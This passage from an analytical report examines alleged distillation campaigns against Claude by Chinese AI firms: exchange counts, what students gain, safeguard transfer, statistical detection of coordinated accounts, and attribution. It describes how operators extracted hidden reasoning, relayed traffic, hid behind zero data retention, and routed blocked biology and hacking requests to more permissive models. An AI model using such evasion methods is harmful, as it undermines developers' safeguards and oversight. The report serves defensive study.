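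The periods covered by the two Alibaba counts overlap by about five weeks. In September, Anthropic did not mention the letter or explain how the counts relate. If the later count includes the exchanges from those weeks, adding the two would count those exchanges twice. Taking both figures at their stated minimums, the combined total is therefore between 151 million and 180 million.

The letter's count averages about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the September count includes all of those exchanges, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the period covered by the letter, which would mean that the complaint had no deterrent effect, or Anthropic later identified earlier Alibaba traffic that it had missed, which would mean that early counts can be far too low.

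The account figures are also hard to reconcile. The figure in the letter was almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, did not give the size of the second, and said that traffic at its peak came from more than 3,500 accounts. These numbers could all be correct if operators discarded accounts quickly, but Anthropic did not say that they did.

The totals are also misleading because they cover periods of different lengths. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges are about half of Moonshot's 23 million, but they took place over two weeks rather than three months. DeepSeek's daily rate was well above Moonshot's and second only to Alibaba's.

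An exchange also does not always become a training example, so the totals overestimate the size of the training sets. Zhipu sent over 3 million requests in ten days, and Anthropic says most were for cleaning outputs that Zhipu had already collected. Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's exchanges were live answers to customers, and Anthropic claims only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of them.

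All these figures come from Anthropic. SCSP labels the February and June counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. None of the six companies that the US agencies named in September responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

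### What the exchanges contained

The campaigns concentrated on the skills developers most want to sell. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic's letter described requests for software engineering and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out a task over many steps). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That speed suggests MiniMax wanted to learn from the best available model, not just collect text in bulk.

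The campaigns mainly sought reasoning traces, and in September Anthropic accused several companies of extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. One company tested more than twelve thousand requests, each trying a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, saved the results and, according to Anthropic, used them to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

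Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of Claude's hidden reasoning traces, and Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly found a way to have Claude turn these references back into text. This bears on the trade-secret argument because full traces are the evidence that Sokhansanj had not seen in July. However, Anthropic has not published the recovered traces alongside the originals for comparison.

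The companies also used Claude for engineering work. SenseTime used it to write the distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to research model architecture and build reinforcement-learning environments. MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software work, according to the US agencies. This help may have been valuable, but it did not involve training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Another capable coding model could have provided much of it, so it does not belong in an estimate of what distillation contributed.

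### How much the student gains

In their joint advisory, the agencies make the strongest official claim, that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies value the outputs but poor evidence of how much the outputs improved their models, since a company may collect far more data than it uses, or use a lot of data for a small improvement.

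Some of the dates in the advisory are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Both came out after the stated period and long after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but the dates would still be wrong.

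The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI had released that model's weights for anyone to download, so Moonshot needed no false account to use it. The agencies also accuse Moonshot of taking significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the White House had already accused Moonshot in July of copying an Anthropic model. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus, and the one attempt on Fable that it describes was Zhipu's. Anthropic's account therefore does not support the agencies' claim about Fable, though the government may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

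Kratsios made a more modest claim in the White House memo of April 2026. He conceded that the copies fall short of the original but described them as similar products that foreign companies can sell at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. His account is compatible with the agencies', since a company could build its whole strategy around distillation and still end up with an inferior model.

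The best evidence from the Chinese side is a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, carried by NDTV. The review does not depend on American companies' logs. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and specialist workers preparing the data.

In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then trained a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult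 answer once and can reuse it many times.

The review shows that the practice is common and that Chinese researchers discuss it openly. It shows less about the companies' best models, because the projects it describes in detail trained smaller or specialised systems, often with teacher models that were well behind the frontier by the time the work appeared. It also doesn't show that the Chinese government ordered companies to copy American models. Eight Chinese agencies encouraged distillation in an industrial policy package in January 2026, but their aim was to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, and Reuters found no instruction to distil American models in particular.

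Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official familiar with the July talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement, and each has an interest in its own account.

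Chinese developers also distil from their own models, which complicates any claim that distilling from other companies' models is the core of their work. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) summarises their technical reports. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, then distilled them all into one general model. For GLM-5, Zhipu used an earlier version of the model as the teacher to recover skills lost during later training.

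DeepSeek's method needs the teacher's probabilities, which a rival's API normally withholds. The student writes its own attempt, and at each token the training compares its probabilities with the teacher's, reducing the quantity

D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next, p(v) is the student's probability for that token and q(v) is the teacher's. D is zero when the two agree exactly. A company can read q(v) from its own specialist. Someone who queries Claude has to fall back on imitating finished answers.

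This suggests that much of the distillation in these models is legitimate and internal. But it doesn't rule out extraction by the companies. DeepSeek's specialist models first went through supervised fine-tuning, and Claude could have written some of the solutions used in that training. If so, the general model would have learned from Claude indirectly.

Some researchers have looked for evidence that a model was trained on another model's outputs by testing whether it misidentifies itself. A team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences prompted Chinese models to depart from their usual self-descriptions and scored how readily each showed signs of a foreign origin. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. According to RTVI, Qwen gave the wrong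 identity in almost a third of intensive tests in one such study.

These slips are suggestive, and more credible because Chinese researchers reported them. But the web contains a lot of chatbot-written text, so a model can pick up another model's name even if its developer never queried the other model. Even a confirmed case shows only that the training data included some of the other model's outputs. A few thousand examples might be enough to teach a model the wrong name while adding little to its ability.

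If distillation were driving Chinese progress, the gap between the best American and Chinese models might shrink as the campaigns grew. SCSP tracks this gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks. Reading approximate values from a chart, SCSP puts the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, a gap of 5 points.

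The gap therefore widened during most of 2025, when the US agencies say the campaigns were already under way. It might have widened further without the campaigns, and American developers were also improving quickly. SCSP itself cautions that convergence does not prove causation, because benchmark scores cannot separate a company's own engineering from what it took from others.

Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved agentic work, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. This is more relevant to what campaigns gain than any count of requests, but Anthropic's September report omits the size of the improvement, the number of exchanges and which student models it trained. The result depends heavily on the student model. A model that already solves most of the problems Claude can solve has less to learn from it than a weak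 model does, and companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek start with strong models.

A more informative experiment would train two copies of a base model comparable to Qwen's with the same computing power, one on Claude's outputs and the other on the best data available without them. The difference in results would be the gain from distillation. Without such an experiment, the view that distillation is one important factor among several fits the evidence better than the view that it is the main one. The companies presumably gained something from distillation, given the trouble they took, but no one has shown that their models would be far behind without it.

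### Whether safeguards carry over

The accusers also argue that even a partial copy could be dangerous because it lacks the original's protections. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards. In September it made the stronger claim that its safeguards "do not transfer". In its memo, the White House went further and accused distillers of using the campaigns to "deliberately strip security protocols", as the Washington Examiner reported.

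Some of Anthropic's safeguards run outside the model. The company uses classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests, and it checks accounts and investigates misuse. None of these safeguards are in the text that a distiller collects, so a model trained on that text cannot inherit them. Anthropic's September wording is therefore right about these safeguards.

Other safeguards are in the model's weights. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and a student model could learn to refuse by imitation if its training data contained enough refusals. But distillers ask mostly about coding and reasoning, where Claude seldom refuses, and they will probably discard any refusals they get, since these are useless as worked solutions. The student will therefore likely gain the teacher's skill but learn to refuse hardly any of the requests that the teacher would.

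The developer of that student model can add its own refusals and classifiers, as it could for a model trained entirely on other data. How dangerous the finished model is depends on those safeguards and on whether distillation gave it dangerous abilities.

Anthropic reports that, in its research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. The proposed explanation is that reasoning ability is general, so a student model that learns to solve hard coding problems also gets better at planning an experiment. If this is right, blocking dangerous questions does not stop a distiller from building a model that can answer them.

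The September report states this finding in a single sentence, without scores or a description of the tests, which leaves several things unclear. A student may already have learned the relevant biology in earlier training, in which case better reasoning would make that knowledge more usable. "Help achieve" could also mean anything from a small improvement on a written test to real assistance in a laboratory. To show that distillation in particular is the cause, the experiment would need a second student that had become equally good at coding without Claude's outputs. If that student were just as dangerous, the cause would be general capability, however the developer had obtained it.

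Anthropic's account of Zhipu shows that safeguards can still keep a distiller from getting a teacher model's direct answers on a dangerous subject, at least until the distiller finds another teacher that provides them. Zhipu wanted to improve its model's hacking skills and first tried to collect answers from Fable. Fable's cyber safeguards degraded the results so much that Zhipu gave up and turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its employees judged their safeguards to be weaker.

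Some users seek out models with fewer restrictions. In a separate case from the same report, the operator of a research platform found that Claude's biology classifier was blocking virologists' requests, and sent those requests to more permissive models. Anthropic does not say that any of these models had been distilled from Claude. The case supports the general concern about uneven safeguards but does not show how much distillation adds to it.

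The memo's claim that safeguards are deliberately stripped needs evidence of intent, because safeguards can also be lost unintentionally during distillation. The clearest published example of a distiller deliberately shaping a student model's restrictions involves adding them. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Such political censorship would support the memo's separate complaint about ideological neutrality, but it does not show that DeepSeek removed protections against weapons or hacking.

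Anthropic is most concerned about models whose weights anyone can download. A user who has the weights can train away the refusals and run the model without classifiers, and no developer can cut off their access. This is true of any open model, including one built without querying Claude. Distillation makes the problem worse to the extent that it makes such models more capable or speeds up their release. That depends on how much the student model gains, which is still unsettled.

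## Detecting a coordinated campaign in ordinary traffic

A single request rarely shows why someone sent it. An example that Anthropic published in February 2026, modelled on real requests, told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and back its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that request, and it looks suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

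Developers look for signs of coordination in the wording of requests, each account's behavior and the links between accounts. The links matter most because an operator with enough accounts can make each one look like an ordinary customer, but it is harder to hide that thousands of them are being run together.

### Requests that draw out reasoning

Requests that try to make a model write out its hidden reasoning are the easiest to recognise. Anthropic screens for them with classifiers that score how likely text is to be an extraction attempt. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the newest version works in two stages. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same arrangement in a different safeguard. A first classifier that uses little compute reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones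 to a slower, more accurate classifier. The first classifier doesn't block anything itself, so it can raise a fair number of false alarms without annoying customers.

Flagging requests for a model's reasoning helps only against campaigns that ask for it, since a request to fix a bug looks the same whether it comes from a campaign or an ordinary user. Asking for reasoning also doesn't prove that someone is part of a campaign, because a maths teacher wants to see the steps too.

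Relayed traffic is even harder to detect. When Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, each question came from a real person who wanted an answer, so a classifier had nothing to flag. A classifier could have flagged Moonshot's requests only when they asked Claude to turn coded references back into reasoning.

### Unusual use of a single account

An account's history shows more than any one request. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs that the US agencies gave in their joint advisory. Several of them concern individual accounts:

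- the account runs day and night, with none of the pauses a person would take;
- a new subscription reaches its maximum use almost at once;
- the balance between subscription use and API use is abnormal;
- the account's identifying details suddenly change.

The NSA, CISA and FBI do not explain the third sign, but distillers are presumably tempted to use fixed-price subscriptions for the kind of work that an ordinary company would buy through the API. The agencies also advise developers to watch for accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise.

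Volume alone reveals some campaigns but not others. The average number of exchanges per account per day differs greatly between campaigns, based on Anthropic's published counts. The figures for Alibaba's longer campaign come from Anthropic's June letter, as The Standard printed them.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
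| Alibaba, June letter | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |

If a developer investigated every account that sent more than 500 requests in a day, the average account in Alibaba's peak-day traffic would be well over the limit, but the averages in the other three rows would be far below it. Lowering the limit to 25 would catch the average account in the June letter, but also a great many programmers. A coding agent usually sends a new request each time it reads a file or runs a command, so an afternoon of ordinary work can pass 25. To catch Moonshot's accounts by volume, the developer would have to investigate people who sent only six requests a day.

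These averages assume that every account stayed active for the whole period, which is unlikely because Anthropic was banning accounts as it found them. If each of Moonshot's accounts had lasted a single day, it would have sent about 56 requests that day, which is still unremarkable. It is less certain that the June accounts stayed under the 500-a-day limit. Each sent about 1,150 exchanges in total, so an account that lasted only one or two days would have exceeded it. Moonshot's campaign is therefore the better example of one that volume limits would miss.

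Per-account limits still make a campaign more expensive, because someone has to register and pay for more accounts. At 26 exchanges per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 115,000 accounts instead of 3,500 to carry its peak traffic.

### Accounts that act together

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic noticed synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods across accounts. U.S. agencies also point to accounts with similar registration details, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). An investigator might begin with two accounts that use the same payment card, find that one of them shares a network address with forty others, and then check whether all these accounts are doing the same kind of work. Any one of these links can be innocent, because colleagues share cards and offices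 share network addresses.

People who run coordinated campaigns use disposable email addresses, virtual cards and home internet connections to hide the links between their accounts. The developer then has to rely on the content and timing of the accounts' requests.

Anthropic says it has tools for finding coordinated accounts but has not published how they work. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, reports the most detailed public tests. It assumes that payment and network records have already failed to reveal the coordination. The study's monitor converts each request into numbers that represent its topic and builds a profile of each account. It then looks for a group of accounts whose interests differ from the previous month's traffic in the same way. Some group will always stand out, so the monitor raises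 an alarm only if this week's group stands out more than the groups it found in past weeks.

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and tested the final version on 17 later weeks. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into this traffic. The accounts in a campaign together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or roughly five per account per day, which is close to the average in Moonshot's network.

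Monitors that judged accounts one at a time caught almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that judged accounts as a group caught simple campaigns, which took their prompts from ready-made datasets, in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 percent of weeks. When the campaign accounts mixed in ordinary requests, the best version of the group monitor caught them in 50 to 96 percent of weeks. Khilar also trained a small student model on each campaign's data. The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student at most 42 percent as much as an easily detected one did.

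Those results are encouraging, but the test conditions favored detection. Campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts observed. A campaign of 50 accounts on a real platform with 100,000 would be 0.05 percent, and Khilar found no usable detector at shares of 2.5 percent or below. A campaign that grew slowly could also defeat the monitor, because its early traffic became part of the monitor's baseline for normal activity.

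There is a limit that no better monitor can remove. Suppose a group of innocent users who behave exactly like the campaign turns up in a fraction π of weeks. Khilar shows that if a developer tolerates false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, then

chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

If the false-alarm rate α is 1 percent and an innocent group that looks identical to the campaign appears in one week out of ten, the developer can catch the campaign at most 10 percent of the time. To do better, it must find a way in which the two groups differ. Relayed requests are so hard to detect because the questions really do come from ordinary users.

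*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares whole blocks of traffic from many users with past blocks of normal traffic. This can detect extraction requests spread thinly among innocent ones. However, an alarm applies to a whole block, so the developer still has to work out which accounts to investigate.

Timing offers evidence that doesn't depend on the text. A campaign needs a program that decides which account sends each request. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar calls this program the dispatcher and looks for traces of it in when each request arrived and when its answer finished.

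Imagine eight copies of a program sharing 40 accounts, each waiting for an answer before sending its next request. No more than eight accounts are ever busy at once, and the number hardly changes, because whenever one goes quiet another soon starts. Forty unrelated customers would produce a total that wandered up and down much more. Khilar measures the difference with the ratio

R = Var(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₘ) / [Var(X₁) + Var(X₂) + … + Var(Xₘ)]

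where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress at a given moment, m is the number of accounts and Var is the variance, a measure of how much a quantity fluctuates. Unrelated accounts give an R of about 1. Accounts that take turns give a lower value, and accounts that are busy at the same moments give a higher one.

The method works best when the developer already knows some of the campaign's accounts. Starting from 20 percent of the accounts in several kinds of pool, it ranked the rest within 20 minutes, with scores between 0.92 and 1.00. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account ranks above a randomly chosen outsider, so guessing would score 0.5. The tests covered 742 accounts on a live test system and up to 3,069 real accounts in a commercial provider's log. The method failed to find one common type of pool in that log when it had no starting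 accounts, and some ways of assigning accounts leave no timing pattern.

Together, the two studies suggest that it makes sense to find a few accounts with a precise alarm, then use text and timing to find others in the same campaign. The text monitor also did much better when some accounts were already known. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, it recovered between 96 and 100 percent of them all, though Khilar also gave it the campaign's size and ideal alarm thresholds.

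### How many flagged accounts are guilty

Campaign accounts are so rare that even an accurate detector is unreliable on its own. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to campaigns, and its detector catches 99 percent of campaign accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent ones. The detector would flag 4,950 campaign accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

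The detector flags 4,950 guilty accounts. It also flags 0.1 percent of 9,995,000 innocent accounts, which is 9,995. Only about a third of the flagged accounts are guilty, and a developer that banned them all would ban two innocent customers for every distiller. In general,

share guilty = b·d / [b·d + (1 − b)·f]

where b is the proportion of all accounts that belong to campaigns, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Here b is 0.0005, so a very small f still produces more innocent flags than guilty ones.

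Now suppose the developer checks the flagged accounts for a second signal, such as a shared payment method, that appears in 90 percent of campaign accounts and 1 percent of innocent ones.

| Accounts flagged by | Guilty | Innocent | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | 4,950 | 9,995 | 33% |
| Both signals | 4,455 | About 100 | 98% |

Although the second signal is much cruder than the first, adding it removes nearly all the false positives. It also raises the number of missed campaign accounts from 50 to 545 out of 5,000.

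This calculation assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that innocent accounts that trip the first are no more likely than other innocent accounts to trip the second. Many real signals are not independent. A company that runs software agents overnight will show both round-the-clock use and very heavy use, for the same harmless reason. If 30 percent of the wrongly flagged accounts also tripped the second signal, about 3,000 innocent accounts would remain and the guilty share would fall to 60 percent. A payment record and a text classifier make a better pair than two measures of volume because they produce errors for different reasons.

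Anthropic appears to be the only developer to have published an error rate. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported in October 2026 that the company's safeguards have a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent. That happens to match the rate in the example, but the report does not specify whether the rate is per request or per account. If it is per request, an innocent customer whose agents send 1,000 requests a day could have up to one blocked every day. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* noted that Anthropic accepts that some legitimate requests will be blocked and has charged for certain blocked requests since 24 September.

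Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. That amount could fall a long way without Anthropic finding any more of the accounts involved. The paper gives no detection rate alongside the estimate, and Anthropic would have trouble producing one for real traffic because it cannot count the campaigns it has missed. Clubic also pointed out that the evidence comes from Anthropic's own evaluations.

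The delay before detection also matters. Clubic reported that Anthropic sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after a campaign begins. Even in two hours, 3,500 accounts working at Alibaba's peak rate would send about 250,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic's entire February count for DeepSeek.

### Legitimate customers who look similar

Benchmark runs are the clearest example of innocent traffic that resembles a coordinated campaign. A company comparing models may send thousands of standard test questions to each, often through several accounts. When Khilar simulated innocent groups working through a set of school maths problems from three or ten accounts, an early version of the text monitor raised an alarm in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as it did for distillation. The monitor detects that a group of accounts shares an unusual interest, but not what they will do with the answers.

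Businesses that run automated agents cause the same problem for account-level signals, because software can run all night. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* cautions that heavy enterprise use produces some of the same signals as abuse, so volume alone does not establish abuse. A large company may also divide one queue of jobs among several of its accounts. When Khilar included such a company in the timing tests, it looked exactly like a campaign.

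A reseller's accounts carry requests from many unrelated people, at all hours and on every subject. Timing and volume do not show whether a reseller has the developer's permission. In the commercial provider's log, the timing method found two groups, of 46 and 56 accounts, that appeared to be relays, with almost the same number of requests on each account. Khilar could show that the accounts in each group shared machinery, but not what it was for.

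Academic researchers often send thousands of near-identical prompts, changing one detail at a time to see how a model reacts, and those who study reasoning will ask for reasoning. Some customers have permission to distil, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may authorize it, for example to adapt a model for the life sciences. The developer can't tell from the traffic alone that this distillation is allowed and has to check its contracts.

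SecureWorld warned that detection based on behaviour can wrongly flag such customers or wrongly clear them. A developer that wants to avoid harming them needs evidence from outside the traffic, such as a verified business identity or an explanation from the customer.

### What developers cannot see

Some business customers pay for zero data retention, which means the developer does not keep their requests or its responses after answering them. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this. But without that text, the developer can't compare this week's requests with last month's, or review an account's past conversations once the account looks suspicious.

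Under a zero data retention policy, a developer can still run a classifier on a request as it passes through, if the contract allows that, and it has billing records and request times. The policy should therefore hinder timing analysis less than it hinders any search for repeated prompts. The developer could store a numerical summary of each request's topic instead of the text, but a customer who had paid to have nothing stored might fairly object.

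The research platform that sent virologists' blocked requests to more permissive models also exploited this gap. Anthropic reported that the platform served researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable, routed their traffic through American infrastructure and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. Anthropic could partly see how the platform worked because the platform's developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but researchers on the platform continued to reach Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

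Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology abilities requires some data retention, along with checks on accounts and institutions. The case supports that conclusion when the danger is a biological weapon. Applying the same requirements to every customer to catch distillers would be harder to justify, because millions of people would give up some privacy to protect a company's commercial advantage. A developer could instead offer zero data retention only to customers whose identity it has verified, but the biology case shows that a verified partner can still pass on requests from people the developer doesn't know.

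A developer that sells through cloud companies or aggregators has even less information. It may receive requests without the payment and registration details that would link one account to another, and the agencies report that some operators also remove identifying information from requests before sending them.

Purchased transcripts leave even less evidence in a platform's traffic. Anthropic could have examined every request as it arrived and found no sign of SenseTime, which became involved only later, when it bought records of the conversations.

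## Tracing a campaign to a particular company

A developer can ban an account once it knows that the account has broken its terms. To accuse a named company, it also has to show who was behind the account and what they did with the responses. An accusation of distillation can contain four separate claims:

- The accounts act together.
- The company's staff, or people working for it, control the requests.
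- The company trained a model on the responses.
- The company's government knew.

Investigators need separate evidence that accounts are coordinated, that one company is behind them, that it trained a model on the outputs, and that officials knew about it. Shared payment methods can show that a thousand accounts act together, but the accounts may belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. Heavy use by one company doesn't prove that it trained a model, because its engineers might send Claude a million requests and use every answer to fix their own software. A company can also train on a rival's outputs without any official knowing.

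Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. Toner told the US Senate in April 2026 that Anthropic's report was the most detailed of those released by the three leading American developers. OpenAI declined to give Fortune (2025) details of its evidence against DeepSeek.

### What each kind of evidence shows

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed the three campaigns it had reported to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax "with high confidence". It cited matching network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, reports from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't judge the quality of the evidence, only the type.

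A network address is strong evidence if it belongs to the accused company. A single login from DeepSeek's office network, for example, would link an account to the company more strongly than many logins from a proxy service. But campaign traffic usually arrives through proxies, so the address tends to belong to the proxy service or to a household whose connection the service uses. Two accounts with the same proxy address share an intermediary but may serve different customers. Anthropic has not said which kind of match it found.

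Request metadata is the information sent with a request, apart from the question itself. For example, a coding tool might send a file path that contains the user's login name. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not say which details matched.

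Requests that identify a senior Moonshot employee are the most persuasive evidence on Anthropic's list, because a proxy's unrelated customers have little reason to send them. A more detailed match is stronger, since many people in China share a full name but few also share an employer and a project. Someone could plant a rival's details, but they would need a motive and would have to do it consistently.

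According to Help Net Security, operators remove identifying information from requests, so only a small part of the traffic may still contain staff details. To attribute the rest, Anthropic has to show that the unidentified accounts belong to the same campaign as the identified ones. If it groups the accounts wrongly, it may blame a company for millions of exchanges that somebody else sent.

Payment records can also fail to identify the company behind a campaign. A card issued to the company would identify it, but a card shared by fifty proxy accounts probably identifies the proxy service. Anthropic cited shared payment methods in the DeepSeek campaign as a sign of coordination, and they are stronger evidence of that than of who was behind the campaign.

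In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic had found the campaign before MiniMax released the model being trained, so it did not have to search afterwards for a launch that matched. Still, Chinese developers release models so often that almost any campaign will come shortly before some company's launch.

An investigator can compare these clues by asking how likely each would be if someone else had sent the requests:

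odds after the clue = odds before × P(clue | the company did it) / P(clue | someone else did)

In an example with invented numbers, an investigator starts with odds of 1 to 10 that MiniMax is responsible. Matching launch dates would turn up 80 percent of the time if it is and 40 percent of the time if it isn't, so finding them doubles the odds to 1 to 5. Detailed staff metadata would turn up 30 percent of the time if MiniMax is responsible and 0.3 percent of the time if it isn't, so finding it multiplies the odds by 100, to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent. Multiplying the odds this way works only if the clues are independent.

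A partner's corroboration is also stronger evidence if the partner reached its conclusion independently. If OpenAI, for example, had traced the same campaign to Moonshot from its own logs, that would be strong confirmation. It would be much weaker if Anthropic had first told OpenAI whom it suspected, or if both companies had only recognised the same proxy service. Anthropic did not name its partners or explain how they reached their conclusions.

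The text of the requests may be better evidence than anything on the February list. In September, Anthropic said why Zhipu's employees had switched to other models, which it probably learned by reading their requests. An engineer who asks for help with a company's private training code reveals their employer and purpose. Reading requests could also be how Anthropic found out about the transcripts SenseTime had bought.

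Anthropic again claimed high confidence in September but did not give its evidence company by company. For example, it did not explain how it connected the shell company behind one proxy service to MiniMax.

Anthropic also does not define "high confidence". US intelligence agencies have a written standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, that separates confidence, which reflects the quality of the evidence, from probability. Anthropic expresses high confidence when it attributes campaigns to companies, but it is more cautious on other points, writing that one user was "likely" affiliated with the Chinese military and that Xiaomi "may have" launched a free trial to collect data.

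### Who else could have sent the requests

An investigator could easily blame the wrong company when several companies send requests through the same accounts. Alibaba's campaign used two main pools of fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic found that some of the accounts had also carried requests from Alibaba's competitors DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An investigator who attributed everything on those accounts to Alibaba would have wrongly included the competitors' requests.

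The quick move is good evidence that one customer was using both pools, because the same work stopped in one and resumed in the other, but it does not identify the customer. To separate Alibaba's requests from DeepSeek's, Anthropic would have needed identifying information in the requests. Alibaba's pipeline added a fixed prompt to every request, which could have distinguished its traffic. Anthropic has not said how it divided the traffic or how many of the 151 million exchanges it could assign directly.

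Even a distinctive method may not be enough to identify a company. Moonshot and DeepSeek used the same technique to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, so Anthropic could not have used the technique alone to tell which of them it was watching.

A single account can have many users. In a biology case from the same report, one account turned out to be a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them took about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other customers' messages were not reliable evidence about that customer.

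A contractor is harder to rule out. AI companies buy training data from outside firms, and a contractor collecting it for Alibaba would send the same kinds of requests as Alibaba's own staff, possibly with the name of an Alibaba project in the metadata. In that case, Alibaba would have commissioned the data but might not know how the contractor obtained it. Anthropic describes the people responsible as "operators affiliated with Alibaba", which could include contractors. A contract, an invoice or a login from an employee's account would help show whether a contractor or Alibaba's own staff sent the requests.

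Only small campaigns could plausibly be the work of an employee acting alone. Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek was just over 150,000 exchanges, which a script sending one request a second would reach in less than two days. But the content makes a private project less likely, because few people would spend their own time having Claude write "censorship-safe" answers about party leaders, while a company that releases a chatbot in China needs them. Somebody also had to pay for Alibaba's exchanges, which peaked at nearly 3 million a day, far too many for one engineer acting alone.

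A company that trains a model on purchased Claude transcripts may never have sent Claude a request. If a model shows clear signs of having learned from Claude, its developer may have run false accounts, hired a contractor or bought records from a reseller. Evidence from the model does not establish which of these happened, so investigators still need evidence about the accounts.

### Comparing a finished model with an earlier version

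Platform logs do not record what happens to responses after a customer receives them. To find out whether a company trained on them, an investigator can examine the model it released. Measuring how well that model predicts text from each possible teacher model is simple but works poorly, because some teachers produce text that almost any model can predict easily.

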